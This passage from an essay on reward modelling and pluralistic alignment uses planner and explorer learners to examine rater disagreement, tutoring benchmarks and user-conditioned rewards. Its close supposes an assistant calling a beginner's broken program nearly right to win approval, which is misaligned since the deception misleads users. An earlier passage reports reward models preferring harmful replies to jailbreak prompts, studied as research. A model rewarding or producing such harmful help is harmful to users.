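The explorers' loss could come from the single number, the missing information about the user, the voting rule or the sharpening. Each cause has a different remedy, but critics of reward modelling sometimes blame the single number for the whole loss.

A single score does no harm if the prompt shows what the user wants, as when the beginner adds "one small step at a time, please". The reward model can then score Reply B higher after one prompt and Reply A higher after another.

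When Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to study hidden context in Anthropic's 2022 data, their reward models, like Anthropic's, handled the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings well, because the prompts usually made clear which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The researchers tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. The model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply in 25 per cent of pairs, compared with under 4 per cent for a model trained only on harmlessness. Both models gave each reply a single score, but the mixed model's score had to combine two standards without information about which one applied to each comparison in its training data.

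When a prompt doesn't show whether the user is a planner or an explorer, a reward with no user variable can't favour Reply A for planners and Reply B for explorers, so one group has to lose. The beginner's request for houses shows almost nothing about which kind of user wrote it. But the missing variable doesn't explain why explorers lose rather than planners. Developers who knew the two averages and nothing about the individual user would choose Reply B.

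The voting rule and the kind of data developers collect do explain it. If raters gave each reply a mark equal to its value, and developers fitted the score to those marks by least squares, the scores would be 0.62 and 0.76. Reply B would win, even though each reply would still have a single score that used no information about the user. However, one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, and raters can exaggerate their marks. These problems may be a good reason to prefer comparisons, but comparisons count a mild preference as much as a strong one.

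Sharpening only enlarges the advantage the score already gives a reply. It raises Reply A's 70 per cent to 99.98 per cent. If the score had favoured Reply B by the same margin, sharpening would have given nearly everyone Reply B, which has the higher average value. Weaker sharpening would help explorers somewhat, but Reply A would still rank above Reply B.

### Disagreement as noise or signal

The planners and explorers in the example disagree because they have different preferences. Many developers instead treat disagreement as error, and if they are right, majority rule and sharpening are both useful. Suppose Reply A is better for every beginner and 30 per cent of raters picked Reply B by mistake. An assistant that gave Reply B 30 per cent of the time would copy their mistakes, while one that gave Reply A 99.98 per cent of the time would avoid nearly all of them.

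Slocum and colleagues make this point against their own method, which worked best at a middle setting, with more variety than standard training but less than full proportionality. They suggest that noise in the ratings may be one reason, because favouring the majority averages out random errors. They cite Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and add that researchers think much of this disagreement is random.

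The 37 per cent is how often crowdworkers disagreed with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other. The two groups agreed 63 per cent of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects. The low agreement could reflect careless crowdworkers, researchers with different ideas of helpfulness, or pairs of replies that were about equally good.

The rate at which raters agree doesn't show whether they disagree because of random errors or different preferences. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and each person independently finds it about three-quarters of the time. Two people will agree about 63 per cent of the time, and the majority of five will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But two people will also agree 63 per cent of the time if three-quarters of the population firmly prefer one reply and a quarter firmly prefer the other. In that population,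 a majority vote removes no errors and always overrules the same quarter. Developers could tell the difference by showing raters the same pair of replies again some weeks later, because people who had made random errors would often change their answer, while people with firm preferences would repeat it.

In an experiment in *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with each other 61.65 per cent of the time. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00 and 66.53 per cent respectively. Some of the original disagreement probably came from people who saw the same qualities in the replies but weighed them differently. The rise is modest, though, and part of it may have come from clearer questions reducing mistakes.

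To find replies that divide raters, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible values instead of one. A cautious developer can then score each reply by a value near the bottom of its range. In the jailbreak test, this cut the share of harmful replies preferred from 25 to 13 per cent in one version of the method. It would also favour Reply B, whose lowest value is 0.7, over Reply A, whose lowest is 0.2. But random mistakes also widen the range, so a wide range is a reason to investigate a reply and doesn't prove that users want different things.

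Whether a disagreement counts as noise also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the developers' own judgment, raters who provide evidence about facts, and raters who have authority to decide how the assistant should behave. An explorer who picks Reply B against the developers' wishes has made a mistake if her job is to extend their judgment, but has cast a valid vote if she has authority to decide.

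The same paper interprets Anthropic's 2022 ratings as evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations and not for agreeing with anyone. When raters disagree about a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, but "which reply helps more?" has a right answer only when it is clear whom the reply is supposed to help. If planners and explorers each judge correctly for people who work as they do, a 70–30 split contains no mistakes, and a developer who removes the 30 per cent discards accurate evidence about explorers.

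## Whether assistants serve exploratory users less well

The 70–30 split between planners and explorers is hypothetical, and so is the explorers' loss. To show that real assistants serve exploratory users badly, a critic has to defend four claims: that raters prefer finished answers to small starts, that training on their ratings makes finished answers the default, that people who work softly gain less from those answers than other people do, and that they can't easily fix this by asking for something else. All four are necessary. For example, a default that suits planners does little harm if the user can change it with one sentence.

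Researchers have studied parts of this chain separately, usually while trying to answer a different question.

### What people rate highly

Some evidence about ratings comes from two randomised trials in a four-week online Python course at the University of Michigan, reported in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025). Students could ask an AI model for a hint while they worked on an assignment, and they rated the hints they got. In one trial, the researchers asked some students to write a short reflection before they saw the hint and others to write one afterwards, while a control group wasn't asked to write anything. The reflection questions were about planning, monitoring progress or evaluating the work so far. In the other trial, everyone had to reflect, but some students got specific guidance on what to write and others got an open question.

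Students wrote better reflections when they had to write before seeing the hint, when the question was about planning, and when the guidance was specific. In each case they were also less satisfied with the hints, and their immediate performance didn't differ.

Students in the trials who reflected well did not do measurably better, so the result is weaker than Choi and colleagues' conclusion that developers who put satisfaction first can undermine deeper learning. Final assignment scores could hardly have shown a difference, since students could resubmit until the weekly deadline and nearly all ended with full marks on most of the work. The trials do suggest that people rate help lower when it requires work from them. Reply B requires work, so the beginner might well mark it down if she rated it straight away. But every student in the trials got a hint, so nobody chose between a hint and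 a finished program.

The finding about planning complicates the case for assistants that make students think first. Lisa's teachers would have liked an assistant that required a plan before helping, and some of the students who disliked the planning questions may have had the same reasons as Lisa. This is only a guess, because Choi and colleagues didn't sort students by approach.

AI raters may not reward good teaching either. While building *CSTutorBench*, a test of AI models as programming tutors, Lane and Kageler (2026) looked for a model to do the grading. One small model, Phi4, gave a set of replies between 91 and 96 per cent, while a person gave the same replies 61 per cent. High scores alone would do little harm in training, because only differences between scores matter, but a rater that gives nearly everything full marks has little room to show a difference. Petukhova, Nguyen and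 Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, cite a worse case, in which a model's ratings of tutoring correlated poorly, and often negatively, with people's ratings. Companies can use much stronger models as raters, and those may do better.

### Models that give the answer away

CSTutorBench has 17 questions that a middle-school pupil might ask while programming an on-screen robot to collect rubbish from a coral reef. Pupils program the robot by dragging blocks together. Lane and Kageler wrote the questions from mistakes they had often seen pupils make. They tested 11 models, all small enough for a school to consider running itself, and told each one not to give answers away. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies, and a person reviewed the grades.

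Eight of the questions, worth up to two points each, tested whether a model could guide the pupil to a bug without fixing it. Three models scored 13 out of 16, and two scored 1. One of those two was gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI that did reasonably well on most other measures but kept doing the pupil's next step for her.

Lane and Kageler call this a "helpfulness compulsion" and think that training like RLHF probably reinforced it. This is a conjecture, since they did not compare any model before and after preference training. The three models that earned 13 points came from Google and NVIDIA, which presumably also wanted their models to be helpful, so training for helpfulness doesn't always produce the habit. Training on code may also contribute. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model specialised for writing code earned only 7 points, while the two general-purpose versions each earned 11.

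Six other questions in the test bear more directly on exploratory users. In these, the pupil had already tried two or three versions of a program before asking for help. One pupil's robot kept stopping, so she tried a loop that repeated ten times and then one that repeated a hundred times. A good tutor would notice that she was on to something and build on it. The models saw every version, but most of them responded poorly to the history. The best earned 8 of the 12 available points for recognising what the pupil had tried, the middle model earned 4, and the worst earned 1. A tutor that ignores a bricoleur's earlier attempts ignores most of what she has done. (Pupils who plan also make several attempts at a bug, of course, and would lose by this too.)

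Petukhova and colleagues agree that models trained for general helpfulness often reveal solutions too early. They state this as background, but their experiment shows that preference training can also have the opposite effect. They trained small models on tutoring conversations and then on 29,390 pairs of replies to students' mathematical mistakes. GPT-5 wrote the better reply in each pair, and GPT-4.1 produced the worse one by spoiling it in some respect, for example by giving away the final answer. The trained models were better tutors than the original models.

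Comparisons can therefore teach a model to hold back if someone designs them to do so. This makes it more plausible that ordinary comparisons, which nobody designed with teaching in mind, have taught models to complete users' tasks for them. The result doesn't support pluralism, because Petukhova and colleagues applied one set of teaching criteria to every student.

### Whether exploratory users gain less

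Trials of AI help in education usually report an average for the whole class. Choi and colleagues cite several with discouraging results. Bastani and colleagues (2024) found no significant learning gains from AI support. Pankiewicz and Baker (2023) found that after AI hints were removed, students who had received them succeeded less often at the first attempt than students who had never had them. Both studies compared students with and without AI help, so neither shows whether exploratory users fared worse than planners.

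The largest study to divide people by how they work concerned AI features in office software, not chatbots. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (2021), a preprint revised in 2023, Anderson, Li and colleagues analysed answers from 1,016 people in 16 experiments. Each person read descriptions of two versions of one feature, one that followed a published design guideline and one that broke it, without using either. For one version of a presentation coach, for example, participants read only that it would help improve the user's style, while for the other they read a list of what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words. They rated both versions on ten points, including whether they would trust the product and feel in control.

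A questionnaire then placed each person on five scales from GenderMag, a method for finding design faults that discourage some kinds of users. The scales cover attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motivation (getting a task done or enjoying the technology), how people gather information, and how they learn new technology (following a process or tinkering). The researchers split people at the median of each scale and compared the two halves.

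Dividing participants into groups revealed 112 differences that weren't visible in the combined results. In one experiment, participants disagreed sharply about whether they would feel in control of a feature that came without an explanation. Of those who wouldn't, 61 per cent were in the more cautious half of the risk scale, while 67 per cent of those who would were in the less cautious half.

*Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, uses the same 1,016 people and 16 experiments but counts how often following a guideline improved a rating for people in at least one half of a scale. This happened in 115 or 116 of 160 cases on every scale, and ratings fell in only one or two. These counts can't replace the 112 because they measure how much people gained from better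 design, not how far apart they were.

The 112 differences are weaker evidence than they seem. With 16 experiments, ten ratings and five scales, there were 800 possible comparisons for each of the two versions of the product. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could have produced as many as 80 differences. But chance differences should fall about equally on both sides of the scales, and in 95 of the 112 cases the lower ratings came from the same side: people who were cautious, less confident, focused on the task, inclined to gather all the information first, or inclined to learn by following a process. Those 95 cases aren't independent, since the same people gave all ten ratings. Cautious people may also trust any new product less, however well it suits them.

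Where learning style mattered, tinkerers were usually happier than people who follow a process. At least 20 of the 24 differences on the learning scale favored tinkerers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if assistants served exploratory users less well.

GenderMag's styles differ from Turkle and Papert's, however. Its tinkerers, like those in the spreadsheet studies, are people who enjoy finding unfamiliar features, and they aren't necessarily bricoleurs. Its scale for gathering information is perhaps closer to Turkle and Papert's hard and soft styles. People at one end collect everything they need, form an approach and then carry it out, while those at the other act on the first promising thing they find and look for more if it doesn't work. Of the 19 differences on this scale, 10 were against the people who act first. The split was also close in the journal version, where the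 people who act first gained in 90 cases and the people who gather first in 96.

A smaller study, *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2025), tested explanations written by a language model. It recruited 53 software engineers who had never used COBOL, an old language that banks still rely on. Each engineer read explanations that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had written for three short COBOL programs. One was the model's ordinary explanation, one was adapted to the engineer's own half of a GenderMag scale, and one to the opposite half.

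On the learning scale, the ordinary explanation disadvantaged process learners more often than it did tinkerers. The table shows the number of ratings that rose by at least a tenth of the scale when engineers read an adapted explanation instead.

| | Explanation adapted for process learners | Explanation adapted for tinkerers |
|---|---|---|
| Process learners | 12 | 4 |
| Tinkerers | 10 | 11 |

Process learners did much better with the version meant for them, while tinkerers liked both versions about equally. A developer who had to choose one explanation for everybody could therefore use the process learners' version with almost no loss to tinkerers. That version mainly added what each section of the program was for, which tinkerers have no obvious reason to dislike.

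These numbers come from very few people. Anderson and colleagues spread the 53 engineers over five scales, which left about five in each half of the learning scale. In a group of five, one person changing an answer by half the scale moves the average by a tenth of the scale. They used that tenth as their threshold instead of significance tests.

The claim that exploratory users gain less is therefore the weakest of the four. The studies that come closest to testing it found that tinkerers were better served or that there was little difference. They don't refute the claim, because they measured how people felt about software and explanations, whereas Lisa's trouble was that she learned to program in a way that put her off programming. But there is almost no evidence that assistants have the same effect on people like her.

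### Asking for something else

Instructions can change what models do. Lane and Kageler first gave their models about 50 words of teaching instructions, then replaced these with about 400 words that told the models, among other things, to recognise a pupil's progress and guide her towards discovering the answer. Overall scores rose by 7 to 16 percentage points for 10 of the 11 models. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers had revised the instructions after seeing how the models did on the same 17 questions. Even with the longer instructions, gpt-oss earned only one point for holding back, so this behaviour is harder to change in some models.

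The COBOL study also supports asking users what they want. The researchers told Llama 3 which statements in the GenderMag questionnaire its user would probably agree with, and on the learning scale this was enough to produce explanations that people preferred. On another scale, they told the model that its user enjoyed technology for its own sake, and it opened one explanation with "A COBOL enthusiast, eh?" The engineer who read this objected to being called an enthusiast and added that an enthusiast wouldn't need the explanation. The version for people who enjoy technology lowered nine of their average ratings. An assistant can follow a request for small steps, but when a user describes what kind of person she is, it has to guess what that implies.

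Beginners are poorly placed to ask for what they need, because they are unlikely to write 400 words of instructions and may not know the right terms. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 professional and student programmers worked on unfamiliar code with an AI assistant. The professionals completed more of the work with the assistant than with a search engine, but the students made no significant gain. One task depended on the term "annular wedge", the name of a shape in a charting library. Although the term appeared several times in the code everyone was given, only the professionals used it in their requests.

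The assistant in that experiment also had buttons that produced an overview or an explanation without any typing. Students succeeded at 18 of the 31 tasks they ended by writing a request, and at 11 of the 13 they ended by pressing a button. The numbers are small, and students may have used the buttons for easier tasks. Still, it makes sense that someone who can't yet describe the help she wants would do better picking it from a list.

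Learning modes are roughly this kind of button. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic gave Claude a learning mode, and Google gave Gemini one called Guided Learning. In these modes, the assistants are supposed to lead the user through a problem with questions, hints and short explanations where they would usually just give the answer. Google has also trained models called LearnLM specifically for teaching. According to Petukhova and colleagues, the LearnLM team used RLHF to make its models better at following instructions about how to teach. A teacher can then decide how the model should behave, which helps pupils if the teacher has a good idea but not if the teacher insists on one method.

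A learning mode could easily give the beginner with the houses something like Reply B, but only if she turned it on, and students don't always want a tutor. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Anthropic in which students handed over higher-order thinking in about 70 per cent of their interactions with AI. Some of those students may have been avoiding work they needed to do, and others may have had good reasons to want an answer.

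Like Anthropic's guidance on reliance, a learning mode separates people who want to learn from people who want a result, but it doesn't separate hard from soft styles. An assistant that opens with "What parts will your program need?" teaches the beginner to plan, while one that opens with "What happens when you change this number?" invites her to explore. An assistant that always asked the first kind of question would be gentler than Lisa's teaching fellows but would teach the same lesson. Developers could easily avoid this by having the assistant accept either way of starting.

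### Why assistants might suit bricolage

Exploratory users have arguably gained more from assistants than anyone else. A conversation with an assistant can proceed as bricolage does, one small change at a time. The beginner can ask for a taller door, decide she dislikes it, ask for the old one back and try a round window, all without knowing what a function is. She doesn't have to decide at the start how to divide up the house. If she decides halfway through that she wants a street of trees instead, she has lost only a few minutes.

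Assistants also remove some of the practical reasons for planning. Alex's teachers could fairly have told him that a skeleton full of repeated instructions is tedious to change, because every bone needs the same correction. An assistant can make the correction everywhere at once, or turn the repeated lines into a procedure after Alex has found out which parts belong together. Planning early is worth less when reorganising late is cheap. (Large programs are another matter, since the assistant may make a change in one place that breaks something in another, and a person who has never had a plan may find it hard to notice.)

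An assistant is also more patient than the teaching fellow who laughed at Robin. Robin could have pasted a library procedure into it and asked what each line did for as long as she liked, without having to fake anything.

The experiment with 32 programmers fits this picture fairly well. In Anderson and colleagues' summary, process learners asked significantly more follow-up questions, while tinkerers tended to take a little direction from the assistant and go straight back to playing with the code. The researchers had expected tinkerers to use the assistant less overall, but found no significant difference. A finished program like Reply A may not be an obstacle to someone who treats it as material to work with.

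But an assistant may not give bricoleurs what they most wanted. Alex typed out every bone and Lisa wrote her own procedures because this kept them close to the code. If an assistant does the typing, the user can still rearrange the houses in her picture, but she may lose touch with the code that draws them. In the same experiment, people got further with the assistant than with a search engine but did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code they had been using.

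Whether this matters depends on what the person is exploring. Someone who wants to find out what makes a good street scene loses nothing by having an assistant write the loops, and may be able to try fifty streets in an afternoon. But if she wants to find out what a loop does, she misses a good deal unless she asks for the code in pieces small enough to follow. Both users take a soft approach, so an assistant that could detect that approach still couldn't distinguish between them.

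### Checking a product without sorting its users

Developers can look for ways their products exclude some users without knowing how many such users there are. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, watched three teams do this with GenderMag. One team was designing explanations for an AI that played a game like noughts and crosses on a larger board, another was predicting when cold weather would damage grapevines, and the third was building a tool to schedule irrigation.

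In GenderMag, a team walks through a task one step at a time on behalf of an imaginary user. At each step the members ask whether this user would have thought of the goal, whether she would take the action the designers expect, and whether she could tell afterwards that she had done the right thing. They must give reasons for each answer. One imaginary user, Abi, is cautious, unsure of herself with computers, interested in the result and inclined to follow a process. Another, Tim, is bold, confident, fond of technology and inclined to tinker. The method assumes that a product that works for both will also work for the people in between.

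The three teams found 83 faults of six kinds in what their AI products showed to users, and their fixes addressed 47 of them. In the vineyard tool, for example, a grower has to compare predicted danger temperatures with forecast lows, shown as two lines on a chart, to decide whether to pay for frost protection. Growers who want to understand the whole chart before acting may need different things from it than growers who act on the first warning.

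The 83 faults are problems that the teams expected users to have, and users may not have had all of them. Anderson and colleagues also cite a separate experiment by Hamid and colleagues, in which people used versions of an AI-powered game from before and after its designers applied GenderMag. Hamid and colleagues found that the later version was better for both users like Abi and users like Tim.

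This uses pluralism as a practical check, since the team removes whatever stops one kind of user without having to predict which kind each user is. A company could check an assistant's replies to beginners the same way, by asking at each turn what someone who wanted a plan, and someone who wanted to play with the code, would each do next.

It would need new imaginary users, though. Lisa sounds like Abi because she doubts her mathematics, but a team that gave Abi a clear procedure to follow would have given Lisa the same thing her teachers did.

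## Training objectives that depend on the user

A developer who doesn't want to discard the explorers' judgments can let the reward depend on who is asking. An ordinary reward model computes r(x, y), the score of a reply y to a prompt x. A user-conditioned objective replaces this with r(x, y, u), where u is the user or an estimate of what the user is like. The Bradley-Terry formula otherwise stays the same:

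P(A beats B | x, u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))))

The highest-scoring reply to the same request can now differ between users. For users to receive these different replies, the assistant also needs u as an input, so the policy π(y | x) becomes π(y | x, u). Without u, the assistant would have to treat everyone alike, and training would move it towards the reply with the highest average score.

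### What a correct guess is worth

In the 70–30 example, planners value Reply A at 0.8 and Reply B at 0.7, while explorers value them at 0.2 and 0.9. If all users get the reply they prefer, the average value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83. If everyone gets Reply B, the best single reply, the average is 0.76.

All of this gain goes to the planners, because explorers would get Reply B either way. Explorers gain only if the alternative is giving everyone Reply A. Ordinary training favours that option, which has a value of 0.62.

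An assistant that guessed everybody's style wrong would give Reply B to planners and Reply A to explorers, for an average of 0.55. If it guesses wrong with probability e, whichever kind of user it is dealing with, the average is

0.83 − 0.28e

This is above 0.76 only when e is below 25 per cent, so a developer who could change the default to Reply B needs a fairly accurate guess about each user to justify personalising. A developer who is stuck with Reply A needs very little accuracy, because the result is above 0.62 whenever e is below 75 per cent. Even tossing a coin for each user would give 0.69.

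The wrong reply causes a loss of 0.7 for an explorer but only 0.1 for a planner. An assistant with well-calibrated estimates should therefore give Reply A only when the chance that the user is a planner is above 87.5 per cent. If its only information is that 70 per cent of users are planners, it should give Reply B.

To apply this rule, the developer has to know that an explorer loses seven times as much as a planner. Comparisons are poor evidence of that difference, even when the developer knows who made them. Conditioning on the user avoids the problem only when the assistant is certain about the user, because then all that matters is which reply that person prefers.

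### Inferring a hidden variable

In variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, u is a list of numbers, z, that nobody observes directly. The training data record which comparisons came from the same rater. An encoder network takes a few of one person's choices and produces a probability distribution for z, whose mean is the best guess and whose variance measures the uncertainty. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a version in which the encoder uses the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, and z shifts the odds of each choice away from a baseline that all users share.

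A penalty keeps z close to a standard bell curve unless the person's choices justify moving it, so the system starts by treating a new user as average. To learn more about her, it could show her pairs of replies to other requests, such as a finished quiz game and a quiz with one question, and ask which she prefers. If she kept choosing replies like the one-question quiz, her z would move towards those of other explorers.

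Sometimes the encoder produces nearly the same distribution whatever choices it receives, so users share one reward again. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and Kim and Kim (2026) found it when each person had given only a little feedback.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that learns from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together, then asks a new user questions and updates its beliefs about her by Bayes' rule. Suppose each answer identifies a person's style correctly 70 per cent of the time. One planner's answer raises the chance that the user is a planner from 70 to about 84 per cent, which is still too low for Reply A. A second, independent one raises it to about 93 per cent, which is enough. The starting beliefs can also depend on the task, which is useful if the same person wants a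 picture on Monday and a lesson on Saturday.

### Weighting shared components

The weights in a rubric could also vary from user to user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, write the reward for user u as

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_K(u) · φ_K(x, y)

All users share the same K components φ, and each user has their own weights w, which add up to 1. Nobody has to name the components in advance, because training finds the ones that best explain people's choices.

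Suppose one component scores replies as a planner would and the other as an explorer would. Someone who gives them equal weight values Reply A at 0.5 and Reply B at 0.8. She would prefer Reply A only if she gave the planner's component more than seven-eighths of the weight. Varying the weights allows for people between the two styles, where Turkle and Papert thought most people were.

Like variational preference learning, this method needs comparisons grouped by rater, and it estimates a new user's weights from a few of her choices. Lee and colleagues also estimate how uncertain those weights are. The table shows how often three methods correctly predicted the choices of users who were not in the training data. PRISM contains real people's conversations with language models, while the users in the last column are simulated.

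| Method | New users in PRISM | New simulated users with very diverse tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 60.2 per cent | 90.5 per cent |
| Variational preference learning | 58.8 per cent | 86.9 per cent |
| Lee and colleagues' weighted components | 61.6 per cent | 95.1 per cent |

For real people, the best personalised method improved on the shared reward by only 1.4 percentage points, and variational preference learning did worse than the shared reward. One reason may be that PRISM averages fewer than six conversations per person.

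An error rate of 38 per cent is well above the 25 per cent threshold, but the two aren't directly comparable, because many pairs of replies in PRISM probably differ in ways unrelated to working style, or hardly differ at all. More encouragingly, the predicted probabilities became more accurate. On PRISM, they differed from the actual frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the shared reward. An assistant that is supposed to give Reply A only when it is 87.5 per cent sure needs this kind of accuracy.

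Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Personalized RewardBench*. They had a language model write two replies to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the particular asker's criteria and one that avoided them. The best reward model chose the right reply 72 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the topic. However, it had no information about the asker, so it can't have been inferring anyone's style. People who checked the replies also rated those that avoided the criteria somewhat lower for general helpfulness, so the model may have used that difference to choose. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation were right only 49 to 68 per cent of the time, though they had just one question per person to learn from.

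### Using an instruction or a setting

The user can also supply u herself by writing an instruction or choosing a setting, such as a learning mode. The reward is then r(x, y, s), where s is the setting. To train it, developers need comparisons labelled with the setting the rater had in mind. They could get these by assigning each rater a point of view, as González Barman and colleagues suggest. Developers wouldn't need to know who the raters were or collect history from users.

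A setting works for a new user from her first message, but only if she finds it and knows which option she wants. Otherwise she gets the default. An instruction in her request needs no separate s, because it is already part of the prompt.

### When diversity helps a learner

Real-world evidence for personalised rewards is mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites a study by Rezk and colleagues (2025) in which methods without personalisation often matched or outperformed personalised ones. Kang asks when an algorithm can learn each person's best reply, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of shared components, with both the weights and the components unknown. The algorithm receives the user's identity, shows that user some replies, observes the choice, and updates its estimates. Its regret is the total reward users lose when the reply it ranks first for them isn't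 their best one.

If users are diverse enough that their weights reveal every difference between components that could change somebody's best reply, a simple algorithm's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Otherwise, every algorithm in a broad class has a worst case in which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

For example, if everyone gave completeness and room to explore equal weight, their choices would depend only on the sum of the two scores, and the algorithm couldn't determine how much of a reply's appeal came from each. Planners and explorers weigh the two differently, which gives the algorithm two equations for two unknowns.

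Logarithmic growth is slow, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. A bigger concern is that Kang's theorems cover only a fixed set of users whose weights never change and who each have one best reply by a clear margin. The students in the Estonian Python course changed their behaviour between two midterms, so constant weights may be unrealistic for beginners. Kang tested the theory only on simulated users.

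Companies may also have comparisons without any record of who made them. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case. A network turns each option into a list of numbers, and the method subtracts the rejected option's numbers from the chosen one's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. For replies to beginner programmers, one direction might range from giving a finished program to giving a small start. When a new user makes some choices, the method gives more weight to the directions that better predict them.

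Kalra and colleagues tested this on simulated driving and robot control, with simulated users who each cared about one goal. For a robot arm that could reach towards four targets, the method predicted 93.5 per cent of choices, compared with 54.7 per cent for a single reward. It also predicted 94.3 per cent of choices by a kind of user not included in its training, after being given 30 choices from that user.

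In a simulated kitchen with four possible tasks, the method correctly predicted 72 per cent of choices without rater identities and 78 per cent with them. But a robot trained on the resulting rewards completed the user's preferred task only 5 per cent of the time without identities, compared with 66 per cent with them. A similar gap between predicting preferences and satisfying them could appear in a chat assistant, where it would be harder to notice because success is harder to measure.

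### Matching the share of raters on each side

Developers can preserve disagreement without estimating anything about individual users. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training a small set of weighted reward models that disagree in the same proportions as the raters. In the houses example, one model with a weight of 0.7 would prefer Reply A and another with a weight of 0.3 would prefer Reply B.

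For any prompt and pair of replies, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first reply and p̂ the total weight of the reward models that score it higher. A weighted set of reward models is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of replies from the starting model is at most ε. Halpern and colleagues proved that for every ε above zero, some set of at most a constant times 1/ε reward models achieves this, however many raters there are.

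The theorem shows that such a set exists but not how to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every share, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP. Halpern and colleagues instead add one reward model at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. On four datasets, sets of two to four models were better calibrated than any single model that always picks a winner. That baseline is easy to beat, since such a model must be wrong by at least 30 percentage points on a pair with a 70–30 split.

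Training requires several raters for each comparison, but not their identities. Many different populations could therefore have produced the same shares, so the reward models needn't correspond to real groups of people. The guarantee also covers only pairs of replies, so with three or more, the share of models that rank a reply first may not match the share of people who do.

How much the set helps explorers depends on how developers use it. If the assistant picks a model at random according to the models' weights, it reproduces the 70–30 split and the average value is only about 0.66. If it picks the model that matches a preference the user has stated, the value is 0.83 minus any loss from mistakes. Halpern and colleagues think matching models to preferences this way would work better than instructing a single model to adopt a viewpoint, citing evidence that such instructions often produce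 inconsistent or stereotyped replies. The assistant could also show the user a reply from each model.

### Offering several replies

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, analysed what an assistant can guarantee if it writes k replies and the user picks one. They proved that for every k, and under mild conditions on preferences, there is a policy with the following property. Take k independent replies from it and one reply from any rival policy. With probability at least

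k / (k + 1)

a randomly chosen user likes at least one of the k replies as much as the rival's reply or more. That is a half for one reply, two-thirds for two and three-quarters for three. No method can guarantee a higher rate for every population.

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee for a single reply, but if 51 per cent of users prefer Reply A, it writes Reply A every time, so drawing ten samples only produces ten copies. Cai and Zheng showed that for some populations, no number of samples from Nash learning can raise its guarantee noticeably above a half. Their method uses a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to write a reply that a user prefers to all the others. This rewards a policy for sometimes writing what a minority wants, because other players are already writing the majority's favourite. They have only partial guarantees that training would reach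 the right policy.

When Replies A and B are the only options and k is 2, the policy from this game writes Reply A about 60 per cent of the time. Compared with either reply, its pair contains one that is at least as good for about 89 per cent of users, well above the guaranteed two-thirds. But the average value is only about 0.74, which is less than everyone would get from Reply B alone. Both replies in the pair are Reply A more than a third of the time, and the guarantee depends only on how many users are satisfied, not on how much the others lose.

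Always showing one reply of each kind would raise the value to 0.83 without any guess about the user. Cai and Zheng prefer independent samples because developers build current models to write one reply at a time and can have them write several in parallel. For a choice this simple, though, an assistant could describe both kinds of help in a sentence each and ask which one the user wants.

The user can also pick the wrong reply. If she does so with probability e, the value is again 0.83 − 0.28e. A beginner, for example, might choose the finished street because it looks impressive and learn little from it. Reading both replies also takes time, and the forty lines she didn't want may put her off.

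### Which parts of the objective may vary

The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues mentions calls to limit personalisation, since an assistant that adapts to each user could reinforce that user's existing beliefs. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that developers should decide what must stay fixed before they adapt anything. They propose a floor of four requirements, in which the assistant aims for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

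Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan allow an assistant to adapt its language, formality and assumptions about missing details. It can also adapt its advice where people have different values and no external benchmark shows that one side is right. Adapting to a user's preference for small steps seems to be allowed, as long as the code runs and the explanation is true.

Kazeev and Phan argue that honesty has to be a constraint, because an assistant could otherwise mislead users to win their approval or to improve their outcomes. An assistant trained for approval might tell a beginner that her broken program is nearly right because she likes to hear it. One trained for good outcomes might tell her the same thing because encouraged beginners persist for longer.

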